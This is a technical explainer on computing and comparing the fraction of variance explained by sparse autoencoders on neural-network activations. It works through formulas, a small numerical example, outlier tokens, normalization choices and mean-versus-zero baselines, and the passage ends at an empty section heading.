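# How to compute the fraction of variance explained by a sparse autoencoder, and why reported figures differ

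## What the fraction of variance explained measures

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely a sparse autoencoder reproduces the internal activity of a neural network. Papers also call it explained variance or R squared, or report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is one minus the FVE. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, name it as one of the two primary evaluations of sparse autoencoders, alongside how much removing a single learned feature harms a language model. Researchers do not always compute the FVE in the same way, so the same autoencoder can get quite different scores.

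### Activations, latents and L0

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and several thousand in larger models. The individual entries are hard to interpret, but several lines of evidence suggest that an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to learn this set from examples of activation vectors.

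It works in two steps, an encoder and a decoder. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the report on a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write them as

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector. The encoder turns it into a list of strengths $\mathbf{f}$, one for each learned direction, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its direction, then adds the products and a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ to get the approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The set of directions is called the dictionary, though people also use that word for the whole trained autoencoder.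 Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions latents and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself may represent.

A latent is active on a token if its strength there is not zero. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, and it is small compared with the size of the dictionary. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for the newer Gemma 3 models have between about 16,000 and a million latents, with a target L0 between 10 and 150. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) sets L0 directly with an activation function called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and zeroes the rest.

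The autoencoder uses only a few latents for each token, so its approximation is almost never exact. The reconstruction error for a token is the activation vector minus the autoencoder's output, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The squared error for that token is the sum of the squared entries of this difference, and the mean squared error is the average of the squared errors over tokens.

Training has to reduce this error while keeping L0 low, and the two aims conflict because an autoencoder that may use more latents can usually get closer to its target. A reconstruction score should therefore be reported with its L0. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the usual practice of plotting FVE against L0, in this case for vectors that describe the Earth's surface pixel by pixel. On one of its two data sets, SAEs with a learned dictionary left 8.4% of the variance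 unexplained at an L0 of 16, against 47% for a baseline with a frozen dictionary. The comparison is informative because both had the same L0. Even together, though, good FVE and L0 figures don't guarantee that an SAE helps explain the model. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token and offer no insight into the model.

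### Why a squared error needs a scale

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) point out in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE* that a regression model with a mean squared error of 0.7 could be excellent or poor, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing how widely the true values spread.

Mean squared errors from different layers can't be compared directly, because they depend on the scale of the activations. McDougall and colleagues note that raw activation norms (the lengths of the vectors) can vary over several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. Because the error is squared, activations ten times as long, with the same relative error, produce a mean squared error a hundred times as large. The figure also depends on how the code averages. Some code averages the squared error over tokens and some over every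 entry of every vector, and for vectors with 768 entries the first result is 768 times the second.

Dividing the reconstruction error by a quantity that grows with the activations in the same way removes the dependence on scale. Gao and colleagues divided every mean squared error they reported by the error of always predicting the mean activation. Lieberum and colleagues, and later McDougall and colleagues, report the same ratio as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its primary measure because reconstruction error depends on scale, and *FineScope* (2025) includes an FVU-style ratio in its training loss to make errors comparable across layers.

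### R squared, for one number and for a vector

The ratio comes from regression, where a model predicts a single number for each case. Let $y_i$ be the true value for case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the true values. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

The numerator is the model's total squared error, and the denominator is the total squared error of a baseline that predicts $\bar{y}$ for every case. The denominator is fixed for a given data set, so, as Chicco and colleagues point out, a model with a lower mean squared error always has a higher R squared. Dividing by the baseline's error gives a figure that still has a meaning when autoencoders are tested on different activations with a different scale.

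An activation has many entries instead of one, and the natural extension replaces each squared difference by a squared Euclidean norm, that is, by the sum of the squared differences over all entries. This gives the reference definition, the version against which the rest of this report measures the others:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \text{FVU} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{x}_i.$$

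Here $N$ is the number of tokens scored, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the activation vector for token $i$, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the autoencoder's output for it. The vector $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean of the same $N$ activations, taken entry by entry. The squared length of a vector with $d$ entries is $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2 = v_1^2 + \dots + v_d^2$. The denominator is the total sum of squares. Both sums are taken over all tokens and dimensions before the one is divided by the other.

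*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses exactly this formula. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, include a factor of $1/n$ in both the numerator and the denominator, which cancels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the denominator as the mean squared length of the activations minus the squared length of their mean, $\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{a}\rVert^2$, which is algebraically the same variance.

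Rotating the coordinate axes does not change squared norms, so the score does not depend on which axes the network uses. Multiplying all activations and outputs by the same nonzero constant, or adding the same vector to all of them, also leaves the score unchanged.

### Scores of 1, 0 and below

A score of 1 requires a squared error of zero, so every output must equal its activation exactly.

A score of 0 means that the autoencoder's total squared error equals that of the mean-prediction baseline. An autoencoder can score 0 without outputting the mean. Chicco and colleagues construct ten predictions that all differ from the mean of their data and still have an R squared of almost exactly zero. If no latent is active on any token, the decoder always outputs the constant $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, and the score is 0 if that constant equals the mean of the data and negative otherwise.

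Negative scores, then, are perfectly possible, and they have no lower limit. They mean that a constant guess at the mean would have produced less squared error than the autoencoder did. This tends to happen when someone applies an SAE to activations unlike those it learned from, and Morelli and colleagues give a clear case. They trained an SAE on the image representations of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, and found an FVU of 0.22, or an FVE of 0.78. They then fine-tuned CLIP in the standard way and ran the same SAE on the new representations. The FVU rose to 1.28, which is an FVE of −0.28. With a model whose weights were an average of the original and the fine-tuned ones, it was 0.65. (Their main text describes a value above 1 as worse than a zero vector, but the baseline in their formula is the mean.)

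An FVE between 0 and 1 is easy to overrate because it is computed from squared errors. The square root of the FVU gives the length of the typical error as a fraction of an activation's typical distance from the mean. This fraction is 0.1 at an FVE of 0.99 and 0.5 at an FVE of 0.75.

### Four tokens, worked through

This report uses the same example data set throughout, which is small enough to check by hand. It has four tokens, and each token's activation has two entries. The mean of the four activations is (10, 0).

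| Activation | Output | Error | Squared error | Activation minus mean | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 1) | (11, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| (8, −1) | (7, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 | (−2, −1) | 5 |
| (14, 0) | (13, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) | 16 |
| (6, 0) | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (−4, 0) | 16 |
| **Sum** | | | **6** | | **42** |

The squared error is 6 and the total sum of squares is 42, so the FVU is 6/42 = 0.143 and the FVE is 0.857. The expression in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's paper gives the same denominator. The squared lengths of the activations are 145, 65, 196 and 36, with a mean of 110.5. Subtracting the squared length of the mean vector, 100, leaves 10.5 per token, or 42 for all four.

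Multiplying every number in the activation and output columns by ten would raise the mean squared error per token from 1.5 to 150 but leave the FVE at 0.857.

It is safer to read 0.857 as a reduction in error than as a share of the variance literally "explained". The autoencoder makes about 86% less squared error than the constant guess (10, 0). In least-squares regression with an intercept, the total sum of squares equals the variation of the predictions plus the squared error, so the model accounts for a definite share of the total. For an SAE, the two parts need not add up to the total. Here the outputs have a sum of squares of 40 around their mean of (9, 0), and adding the squared error of 6 gives 46, which is more than the total of 42.

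All four outputs in the example have a zero in the second coordinate, so the autoencoder has lost everything that varied there. This lowers the fraction of variance explained by only 2/42, because the first coordinate carries 40 of the 42 units of variation. The reference definition weights each direction by its variance, and the variance of real activations can be far more concentrated in one direction than it is here. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found about 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

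### What the formula leaves open

Anyone computing the score still has to decide four things. One is which activations to use, and in what form. Lieberum and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark padding and the start and end of a text, and Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to unit length before measuring error.

Another decision is which baseline to use. Code that doesn't subtract $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ compares the autoencoder with an output of zero instead of with the mean. If the baseline is the mean, a third decision is which activations to average. Delisle and Tan use the training activations, whereas *FineScope* uses the current batch in its loss.

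The fourth decision is what to add up before dividing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) computes a ratio for each data point, averages the ratios, and also calls the result FVU. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sums over tokens and dimensions before dividing, as the reference definition does, but uses the variance of the errors in the numerator instead of their squares. This removes any constant offset from the errors. All four tokens have an error of 1 in the first coordinate, so this formula would give them a higher score than 0.857.

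## Fixing which activations are scored and on what scale

The input to a language model usually contains tokens that don't represent text. Many models take a start-of-text token at the front of every sequence, some data sets put end-of-text tokens between documents, and a batch of sequences of different lengths needs padding tokens. The network produces an activation vector for each of these tokens, and code that loops over every position will include these vectors in the FVE.

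The amount of padding depends on how the sequences are batched, so a score that includes padding changes with the batching. Start-of-text tokens matter more because their activations can be enormous.

### One token can set the score

Suppose the four-token example gains a fifth token with activation (1010, 0), and the autoencoder outputs (1009, 0), an error of (1, 0). The mean activation moves from (10, 0) to (210, 0). The fifth token lies 800 from the new mean and adds 640,000 to the total sum of squares. The four ordinary tokens lie about 200 from the new mean and add 160,042. The total is 800,042, the squared error is 7, and the FVE is 0.99999.

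| Tokens and outputs | Squared error | Total sum of squares | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary tokens | 6 | 42 | 0.857 |
| Fifth token added, error (1, 0) | 7 | 800,042 | 0.99999 |
| Same five tokens, but output (10, 0) for all four ordinary ones | 43 | 800,042 | 0.99995 |
| Same five tokens, but output (10, 0) for the fifth | 1,000,006 | 800,042 | −0.25 |

In the third row, the autoencoder no longer distinguishes between the ordinary tokens, yet the score falls by less than 0.0001. In the last row, its outputs for the ordinary tokens are unchanged, but a single bad output makes the score negative.

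### Outliers in real models

Real networks produce activations like the fifth one. Delisle and Tan attribute the dominant direction in their models to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Their GPT-2 SAEs had an FVE of 0.996 over all tokens. Excluding tokens whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median lowered this to 0.906. For Gemma-2-2B, the same exclusion lowered the FVE from 0.956 to 0.826.

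They also trained GPT-2 SAEs without the extreme tokens. These scored 0.907 on the remaining tokens, slightly better than the standard SAEs, and −2.53 on all tokens. When an evaluation includes tokens that were excluded from training, the score mostly reflects performance on unfamiliar inputs.

Image models have outlier tokens too. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports the FVU of SAEs for twelve vision encoders, both on all tokens and on high-norm outliers alone. The outliers had a lower FVU in every case, sometimes by a wide margin. For the large DINOv2 model, the FVU was 0.001 on outliers and 0.115 on all tokens.

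High-norm tokens can also be the ones an SAE reconstructs worst. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports an FVE of 0.77 for a standard SAE on Qwen3-8B, and −184 on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. Those tokens should carry more than a quarter of the variation, so a score that low would normally put the overall figure far below zero. The two figures were probably computed on different tokens or in different ways.

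### Rules for leaving tokens out

Lieberum and colleagues excluded start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. For the SAEs they trained on a chat version of Gemma 2, they also excluded the fixed prefix that opens the user's turn. Its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

A rule that works for one model may do little for another. The figures below, from Delisle and Tan, give the share of variance along the direction of greatest variance.

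| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position is enough for GPT-2 and Llama. It hardly changes Qwen, which has massive activations elsewhere in the sequence.

Masking the start-of-text token is also different from leaving it out of the input. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without the token, one direction still accounted for 91% of the variance after they excluded the first position. In Gemma-2-2B without the token, the largest direction accounted for only about 9%, even with every position included.

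Some researchers filter by size instead. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, drop the start-of-text position and any token whose squared norm is more than 20 times the median, because otherwise fewer than one token in a thousand would dominate the score. A size filter catches outliers wherever they occur, but it needs a stated cutoff. Qwen Scope's developers removed extreme activations when training their released SAEs for Qwen models, but didn't state the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried several cutoffs on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the FVU with and without activations whose norm is more than five times the median, about 0.8% of the total. The release's sparsity setting is $k$.

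| Layer | $k$ | FVU, all tokens | FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 1.021 | 0.240 |
| 7 | 100 | 1.103 | 0.208 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.225 | 0.329 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.149 | 0.277 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.074 | 0.284 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.063 | 0.242 |

Filtering improves the score at layer 7, worsens it at layers 18 and 30, and changes the rankings. Over all tokens, layer 30 looks best and layer 7 worst, and at layer 7 the SAE with more active latents looks worse than the one with fewer. After filtering, layer 7 is the best of the three, and more active latents improve the score at every layer, as one would expect. The result at layer 30 also depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 20 times the median removed almost no tokens there and left the FVU at 0.074 for $k = 50$.

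### Context length and the choice of text

If the first position in each sequence holds an outlier, these outliers' share of the tokens depends on sequence length, from one in 128 in short sequences to one in 2,049 in long ones. Delisle and Tan scored a released SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on about 100,000 tokens at three context lengths. The FVE was 0.976 at 128 tokens, 0.937 at 512 and 0.881 at 2,049.

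The SAE reconstructed variation outside the largest direction slightly better as length increased, with the unexplained fraction falling from 0.194 at the shortest length to 0.178 at the longest. The overall FVE fell mostly because the largest direction, which the SAE reproduces almost perfectly, made up a shrinking share of the variance. Leaving out the first position helped only partly, as the FVE at 128 tokens was still 0.960.

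The choice of text also affects the score. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the same distribution as its training text, which favors the SAEs. They also tested subsets of The Pile, a large public collection of text, and found that the SAEs performed better on mathematics problems and worse on Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings. Delisle and Tan used WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, so their scores for the Gemma Scope SAEs may differ from the original ones even with the same tokens masked.

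### One constant for every token

The second choice is the scale of the vectors. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations at a given site by one fixed number so that their mean squared norm was 1. This let them reuse training settings across layers whose activations differ greatly in size.

It has no effect on the FVE. If every activation and every output is multiplied by a constant $c$, the mean becomes $c\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, and

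$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert c\,\mathbf{x}_i - c\,\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert c\,\mathbf{x}_i - c\,\bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2} = \frac{c^2\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert^2}{c^2\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2} = \text{FVU}.$$

The proof assumes that the outputs scale with the activations, which a trained SAE doesn't guarantee. Its biases, and any thresholds in its activation function, suit inputs of one size. Evaluating an SAE on raw activations after training it on scaled ones will give a wrong score unless the inputs are scaled first or the weights are adjusted. Lieberum and colleagues adjusted the weights of their Gemma Scope SAEs before release, so these accept raw activations. The adjustment only requires multiplying both biases and the thresholds by the constant that divided the activations. Every latent strength and the output are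 then multiplied by the same constant.

Adding the same constant vector to the activations and the autoencoder's outputs also leaves the explained variance unchanged. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* subtracts the mean of the training activations from all activations, and its explained variance of 0.9978 on test images would be the same if that mean were added back to both activations and outputs.

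### A separate scale for each token

Gao and colleagues preprocess each activation vector separately. They subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then scale the result to length 1. They do this before passing the vector to the autoencoder and before computing any error.

Here the scale does not cancel. Consider the second step alone, and let $\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{x}_i / \lVert \mathbf{x}_i \rVert$ be the unit vectors, with mean $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$. If each output is divided by the same length as its activation, the ratio becomes

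$$\text{FVU}_{\text{unit}} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert^2 / \lVert \mathbf{x}_i \rVert^2}{1 - \lVert \bar{\mathbf{u}} \rVert^2}.$$

Scaling each activation to unit length divides each token's squared error in the numerator by the activation's original squared length, so an error of the same size counts a hundredth as much on a vector ten times as long. The variance in the denominator then depends only on how widely the directions spread, because all the vectors have the same length.

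In the four-token example, this turns an FVE of 0.857 into −2.54, with the same activations and the same outputs. All four activations point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in length, so scaling removes most of the variation and leaves the errors. An autoencoder trained on unit vectors would have learned to produce different outputs, so the negative score is no verdict on the method. Adding the fifth token now barely matters: the score moves from −2.54 to −2.52, where on the raw vectors it jumped from 0.857 to 0.99999. (Subtracting the coordinate average first would make all of these two-entry vectors identical and leave no variance to explain. With 768 entries this is not a concern.)

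Delisle and Tan measured the effect of normalizing activations on one of OpenAI's released GPT-2 dictionaries. On the original activations, the FVU outside the largest direction was 10.9 times the overall FVU. On the normalized activations it was 1.03 times, so the two were nearly equal.

The difference comes much more from the space in which the error is measured than from training on normalized vectors. Delisle and Tan also trained their own GPT-2 SAEs on normalized inputs, then restored each token's average and length before scoring. These SAEs had an FVU of 0.0044, against 0.0043 for SAEs trained without normalization. Delisle and Tan count each token's average and length as two extra coefficients because restoring the original scale uses their exact values, which the SAE never had to encode.

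Naihin and Stambler give a good argument for scoring unit vectors. Most modern language models normalize an activation before each attention or feed-forward block, so the block's input depends mainly on the activation's direction. When they swapped directions between random pairs of tokens, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as when they swapped lengths. Length can still matter, since a standard encoder that uses it did better at detecting sentiment in their experiments. A score on unit vectors is a reasonable measure of how well an SAE captures direction, and should be labeled as a measure of direction.

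### Why Gemma Scope's FVU and OpenAI's normalized loss differ

In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues describe their FVU as "also called the normalized loss" and cite Gao and colleagues at OpenAI for the name. The formulas match, since both use the mean-prediction baseline, but the two teams apply them to different vectors. Gemma Scope's figure is for activations at their natural relative sizes, because the single scaling constant cancels, while OpenAI's is for vectors that all have length 1.

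The text also differs. OpenAI used contexts of 64 tokens, while Gemma Scope used sequences of 1,024 tokens and masked special tokens. OpenAI's short contexts distort the figure less than they would on raw activations, because an outlier scaled to length 1 cannot dominate the denominator.

Delisle and Tan list both families in one table and state the conventions beside it. An OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2 with about 32,000 latents has an FVU of 0.177 at an L0 of 32, and a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents has 0.245 at an L0 of 42. Even if the models and widths matched, we couldn't tell from these figures which SAE reconstructs better. No conversion factor exists, because the effect of scaling each token depends on how activation length and error vary together across the data. To compare the two, someone would have to run both SAEs, put the outputs in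 one space and recompute the score.

Newer papers also score normalized inputs. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, report a normalized mean squared error of 0.129 on "centered and unit-normalized residual representations". They trained on activations from the steps at which the model generates speech tokens, excluding those from processing the prompt. The figure therefore applies only to the directions of centered speech-generation activations, and does not imply that the SAE explains 87% of the variance in the raw ones.

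*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* reports an FVU of 0.110 for a TopK SAE on CLIP, using image embeddings it describes as "mean-centered and normalized". This could mean that all the embeddings were divided by the same constant, or that each was divided by its own length. Dividing by a single constant would leave a pooled FVU unchanged, but dividing each embedding by its own length could change it by any amount.

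## Choosing the baseline: the mean activation or zero

A normalized error compares the autoencoder with a predictor that ignores its input and outputs the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ for every token:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{c} \rVert^2}.$$

Setting $\mathbf{c}$ to the mean activation gives the reference definition of the FVE. If $\mathbf{c}$ is zero, the denominator is the sum of the squared lengths of the activations, and the score is uncentered. The mean has the smallest squared error of any constant, so any other choice makes the denominator larger and an imperfect autoencoder's score higher.

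The term "normalized mean squared error" doesn't specify the baseline. The quantity equals the FVU when the baseline is the mean, because the numbers of tokens cancel, and the smaller uncentered ratio when the baseline is zero. Gao et al. and Lieberum et al. both use the mean.

### Converting one score into the other

The two denominators differ by a simple amount. Each activation is the mean plus a deviation from it, so

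$$\lVert \mathbf{x}_i \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + 2\,\bar{\mathbf{x}} \cdot (\mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) + \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2.$$

The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes in the sum over tokens:

$$\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + N \lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2.$$

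Let $r$ be the squared length of the mean divided by the total variance, where the total variance is the total sum of squares divided by $N$. The uncentered denominator is then $1 + r$ times the centered one, which gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{uncentered}} = \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 + r}, \qquad \text{FVE}_{\text{uncentered}} = \frac{r \cdot 1 + \text{FVE}}{1 + r}.$$

The uncentered score is a weighted average of a perfect score of 1 and the FVE, with weights $r$ and 1 respectively. When the mean is long compared with the spread around it, the perfect score gets nearly all the weight.

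In the four-token example, the mean (10, 0) has a squared length of 100 and the total variance is 10.5, so $r$ is 9.52. The squared lengths add up to 442, which is the total sum of squares (42) plus 4 × 100.

| Output for the four tokens | Squared error | Score, mean baseline | Score, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder's outputs | 6 | 0.857 | 0.986 |
| (10, 0) every time | 42 | 0 | 0.905 |
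| (0, 0) every time | 442 | −9.52 | 0 |

Predicting the mean activation for every token scores 0.905 against the zero baseline, so any autoencoder that does better than this constant scores between 0.905 and 1. An autoencoder with an FVE of only 0.5 against the mean baseline would score 0.952 against the zero baseline, which looks respectable.

As the last row shows, a zero output always has an FVE of exactly $-r$, so an autoencoder does worse than a zero vector only when its FVU is above $1 + r$. Morelli and colleagues found an FVU of 1.28 on fine-tuned CLIP representations, which is worse than a zero vector only if $r$ is below 0.28.

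The choice of baseline can't change which of two autoencoders scores higher on the same activations, because switching from the mean to zero divides both FVUs by the same number. It can change the ranking when the autoencoders are tested on different layers or models. Suppose one autoencoder has a centered FVU of 0.2 at a layer where $r$ is 1, and another has a centered FVU of 0.5 at a layer where $r$ is 64. Their uncentered scores are 0.90 and 0.992, so the second autoencoder scores higher even though its centered FVU is worse.

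### How large the mean is in real networks

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured almost exactly this quantity, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know why some SAEs end up with many latents that never activate. Their explanation is that certain coordinates have large values that hardly change from token to token. These values lengthen the mean, and latents whose encoder directions point away from it start out unable to fire. They measured the severity of the problem by

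$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert}{\lVert \boldsymbol{\sigma} \rVert},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. The squared length of $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ is the sum of the coordinate variances, which is the total variance, so $r = \gamma^2$.

They found a $\gamma$ below 1 for GPT-2, about 8 at layer 24 of the protein model ESM3, and about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The table converts these values, along with 0.5 and 1 for comparison.

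| $\gamma$ | $r$ | Uncentered score of the mean | FVE if the uncentered score is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 8 (ESM3, layer 24) | 64 | 0.985 | 0.35 |
| 15 (AlphaFold3) | 225 | 0.996 | −1.26 |

An uncentered score of 0.99, which uses zero as the baseline, is nearly the same as an FVE of 0.99 on GPT-2, but on AlphaFold3 an autoencoder with that score would do worse than predicting a constant. Someone used to the zero baseline on GPT-2 could therefore be badly misled on a protein model.

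These values of $r$ apply only to the vectors Simon and colleagues measured, which they had layer-normalized. Layer normalization subtracts the average of each token's coordinates and puts all tokens on a common scale. On raw activations, differences in length between tokens add to the variance and make $\gamma$ smaller. In the four-token example, removing these differences by scaling each activation to length 1 raises $r$ from 9.52 to about 182. The outputs that scored −2.54 against the mean on these unit vectors would score 0.981 against zero.

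An outlier token has the opposite effect. Adding the fifth token, (1010, 0), increases the length of the mean, but the total variance grows far more, so $r$ drops to 0.28. The two baselines then give almost identical scores. Both scores are inflated, however, so a small $r$ means only that the choice of baseline matters little.

Subtracting the mean removes one large, easily predicted component, but others may remain, such as the dominant direction that inflates the scores in Delisle and Tan's models. If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance, and the SAE makes almost no error along it, then the FVU in all other directions is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the overall FVU. They found this estimate accurate to within 0.2% on nine models. The algebra is the same as for the mean, whose share of the total squared length is $r/(1+r)$. Dividing the uncentered FVU by one minus that share multiplies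 it by $1 + r$.

### Two meanings of "centered"

Researchers use "centered" for two different operations. The first subtracts the data set's mean activation from every token's activation, which makes $r$ zero on that data set, so the two baselines coincide. The second subtracts from each token's activation the average of its own coordinates, as Gao and colleagues do before scaling to unit length, and leaves most of the mean activation in place. The values of $\gamma$ for ESM3 and AlphaFold3 come from vectors already centered in the second way.

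This distinction affects how to interpret the normalized mean squared error of 0.129 that Du and colleagues report on "centered and unit-normalized" vectors. If they subtracted the data set's mean, $r$ is probably small and 0.129 is close to the FVU under either baseline. If they subtracted each token's coordinate average, $r$ could be large, and 0.129 would equal the FVU only with the mean as baseline.

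Rescaling the activations can also turn an ordinary loss into an uncentered ratio, even if no one chose a baseline. Lieberum and colleagues trained on activations rescaled to a mean squared length of 1. The zero baseline then has an error of 1, so the mean squared error in a training log is already the uncentered FVU. Dividing it by $1 - \lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2$, with the mean computed on the rescaled activations, gives the FVU that they report. The same holds for activations scaled individually to unit length.

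### When zero is a defensible baseline

Statisticians argued about this choice long before sparse autoencoders existed, because the statistics language R chooses the baseline automatically. Its linear regression summary uses the mean if the model has an intercept and zero if it doesn't. A user of the R help list got the same coefficients but markedly different R squared values from two equivalent models. In *Question About lm()*, Krylov (2022) asked in reply whether the mean of the response was far from zero, and quoted R's help page, which states this rule.

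The switch to zero can give a high R squared to a model that has learned nothing. Another post to the list, *R-squared with and without constant*, has an example in which both variables are independent random numbers with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. For such data $r$ is about 100/25, or 4, so a model that just reproduces the mean gets an R squared of about 0.8 against zero. The model in the post did have an intercept, added by hand as a column of ones, but R still compared it with zero. R-bloggers' *An easy way to accidentally inflate reported R-squared in linear regression models* (2017) describes the same problem. Computing the fit from the predictions gave an R squared of 0.0022 for both versions of its model, and the article recommends always computing it that way.

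In *r2 for lm() with zero intercept* (2008), one contributor defends R's rule by arguing that R squared should compare a model with what remains after removing all its explanatory variables. Without those variables, a regression with no intercept predicts zero, so zero is the right baseline for it.

For sparse autoencoders, this argument mostly favors the mean. An SAE with all its latents off still outputs its decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, and the best constant output is the mean. An SAE with no bias term outputs zero when its latents are off, so the uncentered score does measure what its latents contribute. But part of that contribution may be rebuilding a vector that is the same for every token, so even then I would use the uncentered score only in addition to the FVE.

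A zero baseline is also harmless when the activations have a mean of zero. The centered activations in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* nearly meet this condition. The test mean will differ slightly from the training mean, so $r$ on the test set should be small but not exactly zero.

A third case is measuring how large the error is relative to the whole activation, perhaps to judge how much the error changes the vector's direction. This requires the activation's squared length in the denominator. The resulting figure correctly measures relative error, but it isn't evidence that the autoencoder has captured differences between tokens, which the latents are supposed to explain.

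*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* lists cosine similarity beside the FVE. Cosine similarity has the same weakness because it measures the angle between the activation and the output from the zero point. In the four-token example, the autoencoder's average cosine similarity is 0.997. A constant output of (10, 0) has the same average because it points in the same direction as all the autoencoder's outputs.

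Gao and colleagues object to a zero baseline in a related test, which measures how much worse a language model predicts text when the autoencoder's output replaces the real activation. Earlier researchers had reported this loss on a scale where 0% is the loss with the activation set to zero and 100% is the loss with it intact. Zeroing the residual stream (the running sum that carries information between layers) damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss. Their 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale, but with its output in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

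### Errors that are the same on every token

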